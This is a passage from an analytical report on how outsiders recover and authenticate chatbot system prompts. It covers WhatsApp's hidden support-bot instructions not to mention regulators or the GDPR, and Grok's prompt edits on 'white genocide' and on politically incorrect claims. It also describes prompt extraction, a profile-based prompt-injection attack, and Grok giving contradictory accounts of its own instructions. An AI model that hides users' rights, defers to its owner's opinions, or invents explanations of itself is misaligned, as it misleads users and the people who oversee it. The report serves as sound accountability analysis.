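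Most of the blocks resembled notes a company might give new support staff. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) described some that clarified commonly confused terms and others that directed a question to the right page. In one block, WhatsApp instructed the bot never to suggest entering a false age. Cornelißen's *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (2026) mentioned another explaining that refunds for a paid plan go through the app store. Such notes contain little that a company would have reason to hide or a reader would have reason to object to.

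Two blocks were different. The first was on the account deletion page. WhatsApp lets people delete an account only inside the app, on their main phone, with a working number. According to the page's visible text, if someone had lost the phone or number, the account would be deleted automatically 30 days after deactivation, or generally after 120 days without use (365 in the United States). The hidden block repeated these periods and added: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." WhatsApp also instructed the bot not to suggest that the company could delete the account manually, and not to recommend using a different phone with an active number.

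The second block, on the page about reporting and blocking, applied when a user mentioned legal action, a lawyer or a court. It told the bot not to cite WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy, make statements about WhatsApp's liability or engage in legal discussion. It also told the bot not to refer to privacy laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, "including when a user raises them directly". It ended by referring users with legal matters to a qualified professional.

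A few other blocks were similarly restrictive. The Hacker News quoted one on the account-deactivation page that called waiting "the ONLY correct answer" for a user who had lost their number. In another, WhatsApp told the bot to say that the company handles reports internally and not to give further steps or timeframes.

Suppose a woman in Dublin loses her phone, cancels her number and asks the bot to delete her account. Under the first block, the bot would tell her how long to wait and would not recommend the Irish Data Protection Commission. If she then mentioned a lawyer and asked about her GDPR rights, under the second block it would avoid the subject and refer her to a legal professional.

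WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe, effective 2 July 2026, gives users more information. According to The Hacker News, it names the Irish commission, states that users can complain to it or to another competent authority, and mentions their right to request erasure. As Cornelißen points out, users have these rights whether or not a chatbot mentions them. But people are unlikely to complain to a regulator they have never heard of, and the bot is one place where they might have learned about it.

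### A bug and a ban on legal advice

Redact found both blocks still in place at 21:40 UTC on 15 October. By its next check, at 02:08 UTC on 18 October, all 102 were gone, but the visible help pages remained. Cornelißen reported that the blocks disappeared after an inquiry from the magazine WIRED. WIRED and Redact both published on 19 October.

WhatsApp's spokesman, Joshua Breckman, told WIRED that the blocks were instructions for the company's support chatbot, and that a bug, since fixed, had made them appear in the pages. WhatsApp wanted its support bots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice".

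The bug explanation is easy to believe because WhatsApp had nothing to gain from sending this text to every visitor's browser, and the label in the code suggests that it was for a language model. But a bug explains only how outsiders saw the instructions. The explanation for why WhatsApp wrote them has to come from its comment about legal advice.

It does so reasonably well for much of the second block. A support bot could easily misstate the law or comment carelessly on the company's liability, and a user might rely on what it said. Sending legal disputes to a qualified person is a sensible rule.

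It works badly for the first block. Cornelißen argues that telling someone a supervisory authority exists is not legal advice, and WhatsApp gives users the same information in its privacy policy. Someone who has merely lost a phone can solve the problem by waiting, which could justify not raising the regulator at the start of a conversation. But the order as Redact copied it made no exception for a user who had waited the full period and still had an account.

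The removal of the text also does not show that WhatsApp changed its instructions. The company described the fault as the exposure of the text and, in the reported reply, did not say that it had withdrawn the two instructions. The bot may still receive them through a channel that outsiders cannot see. xAI announced that it had already removed its line, and people could check this by looking at Grok's prompt. Outsiders could check WhatsApp's bot only by comparing its answers from before and after the removal, and nobody has published any from before.

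Redact sells deletion tools, so a story about WhatsApp making deletion difficult is good publicity for it. The same post advises locked-out users who want their accounts deleted. This commercial interest doesn't cast doubt on the wording of the instructions, which others could check, but it is a reason to read Saltman's interpretation carefully. For example, he wrote that a locked-out person "got one answer", which was to wait. The instructions called for that answer, but Redact had not tested what the bot told people.

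### How outsiders authenticate recovered text

Authenticating a recovered prompt means showing that the text came from the company. This is necessary because a language model can produce a convincing system prompt that nobody wrote, and anyone can fake a screenshot. Three kinds of evidence help.

The first evidence available is often that independent users have obtained the same text. A prompt that a model invents will usually vary from one conversation to the next, so if several people who have not coordinated obtain the same unusual sentence, the model most likely received that sentence each time. The awkward grammar of Grok's line strengthens this evidence, because two models or two hoaxers are unlikely to both write "all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan reported that several X users had pointed out the instruction.

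The repetition has to be independent, though. Once a sentence has gone viral, people may include it in their questions, and the chatbot may repeat it back to them. A company may also vary its prompts by product or country, so a failure to reproduce the text does not prove it false. Even a sentence that everyone recovers may be only part of a longer prompt, in which another line changes its effect.

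An archived copy can help verify text that was on a web page. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library that keeps dated copies of websites, has a 9 October copy of WhatsApp's account-deletion page with the hidden block in its code. Its 18 October copy does not have the block. The Archive made these copies with its own software, so readers do not have to trust Redact or its files. According to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026), WIRED journalists checked the code of archived pages from 9 October and confirmed that the instructions were there.

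An archive is less useful for verifying a chatbot conversation. A saved copy of Walls's post proves when he published a screenshot, but not that the screenshot is genuine. Even for WhatsApp, the archived code shows only what the company's server sent to visitors. Only the company's reply established that the text was for the support bot.

A company's confirmation is usually the strongest evidence, because the company has the original prompt and rarely gains by falsely admitting to an embarrassing instruction. Babuschkin confirmed the change to Grok's prompt, and Breckman confirmed which chatbot WhatsApp's blocks were for.

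A company's confirmation of a prompt's wording does not make the rest of its statement true. Babuschkin's post can be excellent evidence of what the prompt contained, since users could already see the line he admitted to, but weak evidence of who was responsible for it, since nobody outside xAI could check his claim that Musk was not involved.

### Whether the chatbots obeyed

A genuine instruction shows what someone at the company wanted the chatbot to do, which may differ from what the chatbot actually did. Several reports on Grok treated the two as the same. Latin Times wrote that Grok was "flat-out refusing" to provide the sources in question, and Nolan also described a temporary refusal.

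Another result was less clear. Business Insider, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), reported that Grok called Musk a "notable contender" for biggest spreader of disinformation on X, while its displayed reasoning contained the order to ignore such sources. VentureBeat reported that Walls also got Grok to criticise both men crudely while the instruction was in force.

A single answer can't show whether Grok disobeyed the instruction, which restricted its sources but not its conclusions. Grok could have ignored every search result that accused Musk and still named him from what it learned in training. It could also have used the forbidden sources despite quoting the rule. Or the instruction might have softened the answer to "notable contender" from something firmer.

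To choose between them, a tester would have to ask the same question many times with and without the line in the prompt, then compare the answers and the sources. xAI could have done this easily. Users could only compare answers from before and after the reversal, and a few screenshots from each period would not be enough because Grok's replies varied between attempts.

There is even less evidence about WhatsApp's bot, because Redact read its instructions but did not test its answers. The Hacker News therefore treats it as unknown whether the bot ever followed the instructions. A conversation in which the bot didn't mention the regulator would have been weak evidence, since a support bot might leave the regulator out without being told to. A better test would have been to ask the bot directly where to complain about WhatsApp's handling of personal data, or to mention a lawyer partway through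 a conversation and see whether it stopped discussing the GDPR. Testers could still do this, but only on the current bot, whose instructions they can no longer read.

Other AI systems may also have received the text. According to Cornelißen, Redact found that WhatsApp's server delivered the blocks to Google's and Bing's web crawlers. A user who asked another company's chatbot how to delete a WhatsApp account might therefore have received an answer from a model that had been given the same instructions. Under rules like OpenAI's, that model should have ignored them, but it is not known whether any model did, or how WhatsApp's own bot behaved.

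## Evidence from a company statement: Grok's "white genocide" replies

In May 2025, less than three months after users found Grok's source filter, someone changed the chatbot's prompt again. Users had quoted the February instruction before xAI confirmed it. This time xAI confirmed that an instruction had existed but did not publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from one short company statement.

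### Baseball, HBO and South Africa

X users can tag Grok under any post and get a public reply. On Wednesday 14 May, many of those replies turned to South Africa. NZCity's *For hours, chatbot Grok wanted to talk about a 'white genocide'* (2025) describes a baseball fan account that asked for the season statistics of Gunnar Henderson, a Baltimore Orioles player. Grok's reply moved on to farm attacks and "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song whose title refers to white farmers. When another user asked how often the streaming service HBO had changed its name, Grok answered that the name had changed twice since 2020, then started a new paragraph about "white genocide" (Nolan and Smith, *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, 2025). Newsday (2025) reported that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got a similar reply when she posted her own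 photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?"

These replies concern the claim that white South Africans, especially farmers, are victims of a campaign of racial killing, which the evidence does not support. Nolan and Smith cite police data suggesting that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that theft is the usual motive. They also cite a 2018 analysis by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights group, which found that white South Africans were underrepresented among murder victims. The claim was in the news at the time. Musk and Trump had both promoted it, and according to CNN, the United States admitted 59 white South Africans as refugees that week.

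Grok mostly did not endorse the claim. In the HBO reply, it wrote that it was sceptical of "both narratives". The New York Times' *Employee’s Change Caused xAI’s Chatbot to Veer Into South African Politics* (2025) described Grok as falsely insisting that a genocide was under way, but the replies it quoted were not that strong.

The off-topic replies stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of them. Nobody outside the company can now say how many there were. NBC News counted more than 20, according to The Daily Beast, while VentureBeat wrote that Grok had posted such replies in nearly every thread. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer, and posted its explanation late on Thursday.

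### The statement, line by line

xAI began with the time and place of the change. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, it wrote, "an unauthorized modification was made to the Grok response bot's prompt on X". This settled how the change reached Grok, which the replies alone could not do. In 2024, Anthropic had made a version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge constantly, and it did so by amplifying a concept inside the model without touching the prompt. An outsider looking only at Grok's replies could not have ruled out something similar.

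Outsiders cannot check the time xAI gave for the change. Nolan and Smith wrote that users had noticed the pattern over "the last few days", which would put some replies before the change, but other reporters wrote that the replies began on Wednesday. xAI also did not say when it removed the instruction. The instruction had probably been in place for several hours when users noticed the replies on Wednesday afternoon.

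xAI then made its main admission, that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". This is much more direct than Google's remark that it had "tuned" Gemini, but xAI named neither the topic nor the response, and did not mention South Africa anywhere in the statement.

xAI added that the change violated its "internal policies and core values", without citing a policy. Readers therefore cannot tell whether xAI objects to dictating Grok's political answers at all or only to doing so without approval. It also wrote that it had conducted "a thorough investigation", and gave no findings beyond those already described and one more: somebody had "circumvented" the existing review process for prompt changes. It did not explain how.

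xAI's statement mentions employees only among the remedies, where the company promises to stop them from changing the prompt without review. The New York Times and Newsday both reported that xAI had blamed an employee for the change. That is a sensible inference, since few other people could have had access, but xAI did not say so. CNN attributed the phrase "rogue employee" to the company, but it came from one of Grok's replies.

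xAI did not release the wording, the author's name, the motive or a report of the investigation in the days that followed. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* looked at the prompts xAI had begun to publish and found mostly technical instructions, with no sign of the line that had caused the trouble. CNN asked who the employee was and whether xAI had suspended or dismissed them, and had no answer by the time it published. The following week's account in NZCity still had no name.

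### What Grok said about its instructions

While the replies were still appearing, some users got Grok to say what was causing them. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) describes an exchange in which someone asked whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spreads misinformation. After an equivocal paragraph about Kennedy, Grok wrote that it was "instructed to accept white genocide as real" and to treat the song as racially motivated. It told another user that it had to accept the claims "as real based on the provided facts". The social scientist Zeynep Tufekci obtained what Grok presented as the text of the change, though Platformer cautioned that chatbots make such things up.

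These replies deserve some weight because the instruction was probably still in the prompt, where the model could copy it, and two conversations produced similar wording. But Grok also had access to what people were posting about it. CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed’* (2025) reproduced the behaviour from several accounts and asked Grok whether someone had programmed it. Grok cited users' posts and news reports about its odd replies, concluded that somebody had probably made a deliberate adjustment, and pointed to Musk's influence. It could have reached that conclusion from public sources alone, and the similar wording in the two conversations may not have been independent.

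Grok's later explanations contradicted one another. On Thursday morning, it told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas. It told Fortune that its creators at xAI had explicitly directed it to accept the narrative. In Straight Arrow News' *Musk’s Grok giving unsolicited comments about ‘white genocide’ in South Africa* (2025), it blamed a glitch involving its training data. After xAI posted its statement, Grok began to blame a rogue employee, and when a Rolling Stone writer asked whether that employee was Musk, it said it highly doubted that. By then xAI had presumably removed the instruction, so Grok could no longer copy from it but could repeat the extensive news coverage.

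Even the best of these accounts does not fit the replies well. If the instruction was to accept the genocide claim as real, Grok often didn't follow it. Its training or another line in the prompt may have counteracted the instruction, or the real instruction may have been milder than Grok's version of it. The text of the instruction would show which explanation is right, but only xAI has it.

### One employee, an order from above or a careless rule

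A badly written rule, whoever wrote it, can explain why Grok answered a baseball question with South African politics. Golbeck noticed that Grok made nearly the same points whatever people asked, although chatbot answers normally vary. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response and made it appear far more often than intended.

A line in the system prompt would cause this behavior. Suppose someone wrote an instruction about how to treat claims of white genocide but did not limit it to questions about South Africa. The model would receive it before every question, including those about baseball, and might treat it as something to mention each time. Platformer noted that two computer scientists interviewed by 404 Media also suspected the system prompt, because someone who wanted to change a bot's output very quickly, with no regard for side effects, would edit it.

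The rule was therefore very likely written carelessly. The main alternative is that its author wanted the replies to look absurd, and VentureBeat raised the possibility that a disgruntled employee was making a statement. No public evidence supports this explanation.

It is harder to say whether the author acted alone. On the Tuesday, Musk shared a post claiming that each white cross along a South African road stood for a murdered white farmer, and added "So many crosses". When users asked Grok if this was true, it replied that the crosses commemorate farmers of any race, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. The prompt change came the next morning.

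That sequence gives both an employee and Musk a motive. Gizmodo acknowledges that an employee may have seen Grok correct Musk and decided to help him, but it favours the explanation that Musk was annoyed and asked for a change. It recalls that in 2023, after a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl drew 29 million views and Musk's own drew 9 million, Musk flew back to Twitter's headquarters and demanded changes to the algorithm.

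In xAI's February explanation, Babuschkin expressly denied that Musk was involved, but the company's May statement contains no such denial. This is suggestive but weak evidence, because Babuschkin was replying informally to other users, and a formal company statement might omit the point for many reasons. Musk kept quiet about the replies in the first days. DiResta observed in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that he was posting about South African politics and a video game character instead.

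The time of the edit isn't evidence for or against Musk's involvement. It prompted jokes about his late nights, but he was travelling in the Middle East with Trump, and it was early afternoon in Qatar. Gizmodo concedes that there is no proof he was involved.

The public facts do not show whether an employee made the edit alone or on request, though the access log and the messages sent that night probably would. Grok generated the argument that Musk, as the boss, "wouldn't need to sneak around", which is reasonable, since an owner can order a change through the usual channels. But an owner in a hurry can also tell an engineer to skip the review, and the company could then truthfully call the edit unauthorised under its written rules.

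### Doubts about the Holocaust

On Thursday 15 May, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. The Independent (2025) reported that Grok cited historical records for a figure of about six million, then wrote that it was sceptical because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It also condemned the genocide unequivocally. Historians have ample evidence for the six million figure, including Nazi records and population data from before and after the war.

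On Friday, another user asked Grok why it had been sceptical. Its reply, quoted in Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025), blamed the change of 14 May for making Grok question "mainstream narratives". Another reply, quoted by Futurism (2025), described its Holocaust answer as "nuanced, not skeptical".

Some coverage attributed the first explanation to xAI. NZCity, for example, attributed the words "programming error, not intentional denial" to the company, but they match a reply that Futurism quotes from Grok. On 19 May, The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the two events were connected.

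The same prompt change might have caused both Grok's South African replies and its Holocaust reply. The text that Tufekci obtained reportedly included an instruction to be broadly sceptical of mainstream narratives, and The Decoder suggested that Grok had accidentally applied this to the Holocaust. However, that text is unconfirmed, and the Holocaust reply came the day after the South African replies had stopped. If xAI had restored the old prompt by then, the change could not have affected the later reply.

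Another line in Grok's prompt is at least as likely a cause. xAI published the prompt on GitHub, a website where developers share code, and on Thursday it included: "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." The New York Times linked this to a reply about the actor Timothée Chalamet, in which Grok wrote that it was cautious about mainstream sources on his career. The same distrust might well lead Grok to doubt the standard figure for the Holocaust death toll. Grok also told a user that the 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump had probably been at least partly staged.

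The published sceptical line cannot be the whole explanation, though. By 21 May, The Decoder found Grok answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources, while NZCity's account from about the same time described the line as still active. Grok's answers may have varied from one attempt to the next, or xAI may have changed something else. The 14 May edit remains a possible cause, but the main evidence for it is Grok's own statements. Whether the edit or the line was the cause matters for xAI's responsibility, because xAI disowned the edit but had approved the line.

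### Three promises

xAI promised three things:

1. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, starting immediately, so that the public could review them and give feedback on every prompt change.
2. It would add checks and measures to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
3. It would set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to respond to incidents with Grok's answers that automated systems had missed.

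The first promise went further than most companies had gone, but it applies only to prompts. The Decoder pointed out that Grok's answers about misinformation had shifted in April even though, according to xAI, the prompt had stayed the same. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for openness about other ways of steering the model. DiResta wanted companies to disclose any manual adjustment they make in response to the news or an executive's decision. She also wondered whether xAI would stop publishing prompts as soon as doing so embarrassed Musk.

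The second promise was to enforce a review requirement that xAI said it already had. GitHub lets outsiders propose edits to a published file, and one user, ExistentialEnso, proposed a line telling Grok always to regard claims of white genocide in South Africa as true. NZCity reports that an xAI engineer accepted it. xAI reversed the edit before it took effect on X, so either a later check worked or somebody noticed in time. But requiring a review does little good if reviewers approve edits like this one, which repeated the instruction that had caused the scandal.

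Monitoring would not prevent an incident like this one, but it would shorten the hours in which Grok posted about South Africa before anyone stopped it. Platformer called the new monitoring team a rare investment in safety by Musk, provided that xAI followed through, and noted that the company had just missed its own deadline for a finished AI safety framework. Grok had more problems in July, which tested all three of xAI's promises.

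### Responsibility for an unauthorised change

xAI called the change unauthorised, meaning that it broke the company's own rules. That matters inside the company, where it may decide who loses a job, but it matters less to the people who read the replies. They saw an official account on a network that xAI owned, and they could not have known that the company had not approved the message.

xAI does have a defence. No company can stop every insider from breaking its rules, and large products need a fast way to change a prompt in an emergency. xAI ended the replies within hours and admitted the political instruction within two days. If one person deliberately defeated well-built controls, much of the blame belongs to that person.

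xAI did not say how the person who edited the prompt got around its controls, so outsiders cannot tell whether those controls were well built. The person may have used stolen credentials or an emergency procedure. A colleague may have approved the edit without reading it. Or the system may have let anyone with access save a new prompt, expecting them to ask first but without enforcing review. xAI's promise to "ensure" that employees cannot edit the prompt without review suggests that some of them previously could.

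The February incident weakens xAI's defence, because by May the company had known for eleven weeks that one person's edit could reach the public and embarrass it. If the same vulnerability was still there, the people who left it in place share responsibility with whoever used it.

The investor Paul Graham wrote during the incident that it would be "really bad" if the people who controlled widely used AIs were editorialising on the fly. xAI in effect answered that the people in control had not done it. If so, someone acting without their approval had been able to put a political message in front of X's users for hours. Google had published an explanation of Gemini's pictures under the name of a senior vice president. xAI's statement came from a company account, and the May coverage names no executive who took responsibility for the controls.

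## Evidence from published prompts: Grok from July 2025 onward

In May 2025, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, as it had promised after the "white genocide" replies. Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler on X. Outsiders soon found a plausible cause in the published file, but xAI then blamed other text that had never been in that file.

### Two suspicious lines

On Friday 4 July, Musk wrote on X that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that by Tuesday Grok was calling itself MechaHitler, after a character in the video game Wolfenstein. It later described its use of the name as "pure satire". In another thread, it claimed to recognise a woman in a screenshot, tagged an account as hers and accused her of celebrating the deaths of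 white children in the Texas floods. The fact-checking site PolitiFact quotes a reply that mentioned "camps and worse" and called the approach effective "because it's total". By early evening on the US east coast, Grok was posting retractions, one of which blamed "an earlier model iteration".

The prompt that xAI had published for Grok 3 instructed it to find sources from all sides for questions about current events, subjective claims or statistics, and to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". It added that Grok need not repeat this to the user. The prompt also said that a response "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated.

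Willison, in *14 posts tagged "grok"*, guessed on 10 July that these lines were the root of the problem. That was reasonable, since a model told to distrust the press and not to avoid offensive claims has fewer grounds for rejecting a conspiracy theory. xAI removed the second line from Grok 3's prompt after Grok's posts, which suggests the line was at fault but doesn't prove it, because a company facing a scandal may delete any sentence that reads badly, whether or not it did harm. OpenAI had already found that an equally suspicious line in ChatGPT's prompt did not cause ChatGPT's flattery.

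xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the antisemitic posts, and Willison was surprised that its prompt included the sentence about politically incorrect claims. This was another reason for doubt, because it would be strange for xAI to give a newer model a sentence it believed had produced the posts. Perhaps different people maintained the two prompts, or nobody compared them.

### The instructions xAI blamed

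On 12 July, xAI apologised and posted an explanation from the Grok account on X, which had also posted the antisemitic replies. Readers who had learned not to trust Grok's explanations of itself had to work out that this one came from the company.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that the trouble began with a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update changed what xAI called an "upstream code path", meaning software that handles material before it reaches the model, and unexpectedly brought back deprecated instructions about how Grok should interpret posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, so it ended at about 3 p.m. on 8 July.

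xAI identified three passages as responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third asked Grok to reply "just like a human" and to keep the reply engaging.

Together, these instructions could lead Grok to join in with hateful posts. Suppose several people in a thread are trading antisemitic jokes and one of them tags Grok. The bot receives the earlier posts along with instructions to match their tone, be entertaining and not worry about giving offence. The obvious continuation is another antisemitic joke. The same instructions might do no harm in a thread about baseball. xAI concluded that the lines had made Grok reinforce any leanings already present in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused.

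Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, reported that the sentence about offending people did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. The data scientist Jeremy Howard made the same point in a Hacker News discussion, *Grok 4 Heavy Protects it's System prompt*, and wrote that xAI's public GitHub repository of prompts "isn't synced with what's in prod", meaning the live product.

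xAI's account explains the absence, because the lines came from other code. It also means that for 16 hours the published prompt was not the whole of what the X bot received. xAI had promised in May to let the public review every prompt change, but this change arrived as a software update. A reader who checked GitHub that morning could have studied every published line without seeing the ones that xAI would later blame.

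If xAI had used the "deprecated" instructions at any time since it began publishing its prompts in May, they should have appeared in the file's history. Either xAI had retired them before May, or the bot ran for a time on text that xAI left out of the file.

### How far to believe the explanation

xAI's evidence was of the right kind. It described "multiple ablations and experiments", which in this setting means removing lines from the prompt and comparing the answers. The timing fits as well. But xAI released its conclusion without the test results, and outsiders did not have the old code. It also had a reason to prefer this explanation, since reviving old instructions by mistake is an accident, whereas the changes Musk had advertised on 4 July were deliberate.

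Musk had given a different account on 9 July, when he wrote that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. The two accounts are compatible, because instructions to match users' tone would make a bot more compliant. But Musk put more of the blame on users and did not mention an instruction.

xAI stressed that the faulty update was independent of the underlying language model. Two days earlier the software developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, had called it credulous to put the episode down to a prompt update. Other companies' models, Bicking argued, cannot be pushed into Nazism by a tweak to the prompt, and if Grok could be, then xAI had taken a looser approach to safety. Bicking's claim about other models needs testing, but xAI's account does not refute the argument. A few careless lines may have set off the posts while Grok's training determined how far they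 went. On training, as The Decoder pointed out, xAI disclosed very little, even though it published its prompts.

The episode also tested the round-the-clock monitoring team that xAI had promised in May. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. If xAI meant California time, the bot stayed online for at least three more hours.

### Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions

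Another problem appeared in the same week, but nobody found an instruction that caused it. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, described paying for an account on 11 July and asking Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. In its displayed reasoning, Grok wrote that it has no personal opinions. It then searched the web for Musk's stance and X for his posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. It wrote that Musk's views could provide context, "given his influence". The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

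Other users got similar results. The Verge's *Grok searches for Elon Musk’s opinion before answering tough questions* reported a test in which Howard asked Grok for its opinion on the same conflict. By Howard's count, 54 of the 64 citations in the answer were about Musk. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) described the same behavior with questions about abortion, the First Amendment and US immigration. Grok did not search for Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango.

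Grok did not do this consistently. One user asked Willison's question and saw Grok search for its own earlier statements, then answer "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran five searches and gave a long answer despite the one-word limit, including a table comparing each side's arguments.

An xAI employee had told Grok in February to ignore sources critical of Musk, so it was natural to suspect a hidden instruction. Willison asked Grok for its system prompt, and it readily recited one. For controversial questions, that prompt called for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders", which is nearly the opposite of looking up only Musk. Willison also obtained the instructions for the search tool, and they did not mention Musk either. The prompt allowed Grok to discuss its instructions with users who explicitly asked, so it did not require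 secrecy.

Willison therefore had to infer a cause from the model's behaviour. The prompt identifies the model as Grok 4, built by xAI, and Grok's training data presumably included the fact that Musk owns xAI. When a user asks for a personal opinion that Grok does not have, the nearest substitutes are its owner's views and its own past statements, so it searches for those. The effect of rewording the question supports this explanation, because asking what "one" should think does not ask for Grok's own opinion. Willison thought there was a good chance the behaviour was unintended.

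These tests could not rule out other causes. xAI might have rewarded agreement with Musk during post-training, deliberately or through its choice of examples, which would not appear in a system prompt. An unpublished instruction was also possible, as xAI's account of the antisemitic posts showed a day later. But both texts that Willison recovered would have had to omit it, and it would not easily explain why replacing "you" with "one" changed the result.

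xAI soon gave an explanation close to Willison's. On 13 July, The Decoder reported a developer's comment inside the published prompt. In it, xAI wrote that taking preferences from the public statements of Grok's developers was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model. On 15 July, xAI added that when users asked "What do you think?", Grok reasoned that it had no opinion and searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to "align itself with the company". xAI could examine the model far more closely than Willison could, so its agreement counts for something. It also suited xAI to describe the habit as an accident.

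Willison (2025) reproduced two edits that xAI made to the published prompts at that point. In one, xAI told Grok that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not rely on what "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI" had stated. The other addressed how Grok 4 responded when asked for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web and drew on viral posts about the earlier "MechaHitler" incident. xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and later added "even when asked" to the rule.

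For the searches, the published prompt was useful mainly as a record of the repair. If xAI and Willison are right that Grok 4's habit of consulting Musk's views came from the trained model, even its full instructions would not have explained the habit. The prompt edit was only a patch, and outsiders could not tell from the file whether the promised fix to the model ever followed.

### What the repository leaves out

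Even so, xAI published more than most of its competitors. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found in November that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers disclosed no system prompts for their leading systems. Of the companies compared, only xAI and Anthropic did, and Anthropic left out the descriptions of tools. xAI's repository covered Grok 4, Grok 3, the X reply bot and a feature that explains posts. It also included text that xAI adds before requests from other developers' applications.

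The institute described this as the full text used across Grok's products, but it was incomplete. The July instructions had been missing, and so were the prompts for Grok's personas. Outsiders learned of the persona prompts through a leak, when 404 Media reported that Grok's website was exposing them. The personas included a romantic anime character, a therapist and a "crazy conspiracist" meant to convince users of theories about a secret global cabal.

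In July 2025, a subscriber to Grok 4 Heavy, a version that cost $300 a month, told Howard that it refused to show its system prompt and confirmed that its instructions forbade this. Willison contrasted the refusal with Babuschkin's February statement that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected. Babuschkin had since deleted that post. Howard was sure the blocking was intentional, because a monitoring program seemed to cut answers off partway. Willison later added that this might be a display fault.

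Willison also raised the possibility that when Grok 4 Heavy did produce prompt text, it had searched the web, found the regular Grok 4 prompt and recited that. Outsiders would normally check whether a published prompt is in use by recovering the live prompt and comparing the two. If the chatbot can search the web, even a perfect match may only show that it found the published copy.

The published files are also templates with gaps that software fills in, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automated page of statistics about the repository. The finished prompt can therefore contain text that readers of the files won't see. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location, so an attacker could write a command that took effect only for one person. In August 2026, Grok posted false and violent statements.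 IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) linked them to text in users' profiles, which no published system prompt would reveal, but that explanation came from Grok, without confirmation from the company.

### A file that fell behind

In July 2025, Willison thought xAI was updating the repository by hand, which he called "clearly not adequate for the job". He proposed that the files update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. That would prevent forgotten updates, but it might not have caught the July fault, because a copy of the prompt file would still have omitted instructions that other code added afterwards. To catch those, xAI would have to publish the assembled text that the model receives, with users' details removed.

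Updates then seem to have stopped for a long time. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse dated the last change to six months earlier and rated the repository "Inactive", although the description on the same page still called it actively updated. Reporting from January 2026 also put the last change to the safety guidelines at about November 2025. In April 2026, *System Prompts Leaks*, a prompt collection maintained by outsiders, listed text for Grok 4.2, which it described as xAI's latest. If Grok 4.2 arrived after November, as seems likely, the repository had no new entry for it, and people who wanted to read the current prompt again had to rely on recovered text.

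The May figures do not show whether xAI resumed updating the files later in 2026. Even a recent edit would not prove that the files match the product, for the same reason that the clean file of 8 July 2025 did not.

### The guidelines and the sexualised images

At the start of 2026, many users had Grok remove the clothing from photographs of women and children. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before posts by Musk drew a surge of users. X then restricted image creation to paying users and later announced that it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's X account for images of real people in revealing clothing.

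In this case, the published files contained relevant wording. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* quoted xAI's safety guidelines on GitHub, which prohibited helping anyone who clearly intended to create or distribute child sexual abuse material. The guidelines also instructed Grok to assume good intent and advised that the words "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. That advice may be harmless for questions about a novel, but it is dangerous in a product that edits photographs.

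It is less clear whether the wording affected the images. The guidelines had not changed for about two months, so they cannot explain why Grok's output rose roughly fourteenfold within days. They might explain why Grok complied with so many requests, but only if the image feature received them, and their presence on GitHub does not prove that it did. Because the wording was published, outsiders could at least criticise it, which they could not do with the instruction behind Gemini's pictures.

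### Dates without reasons

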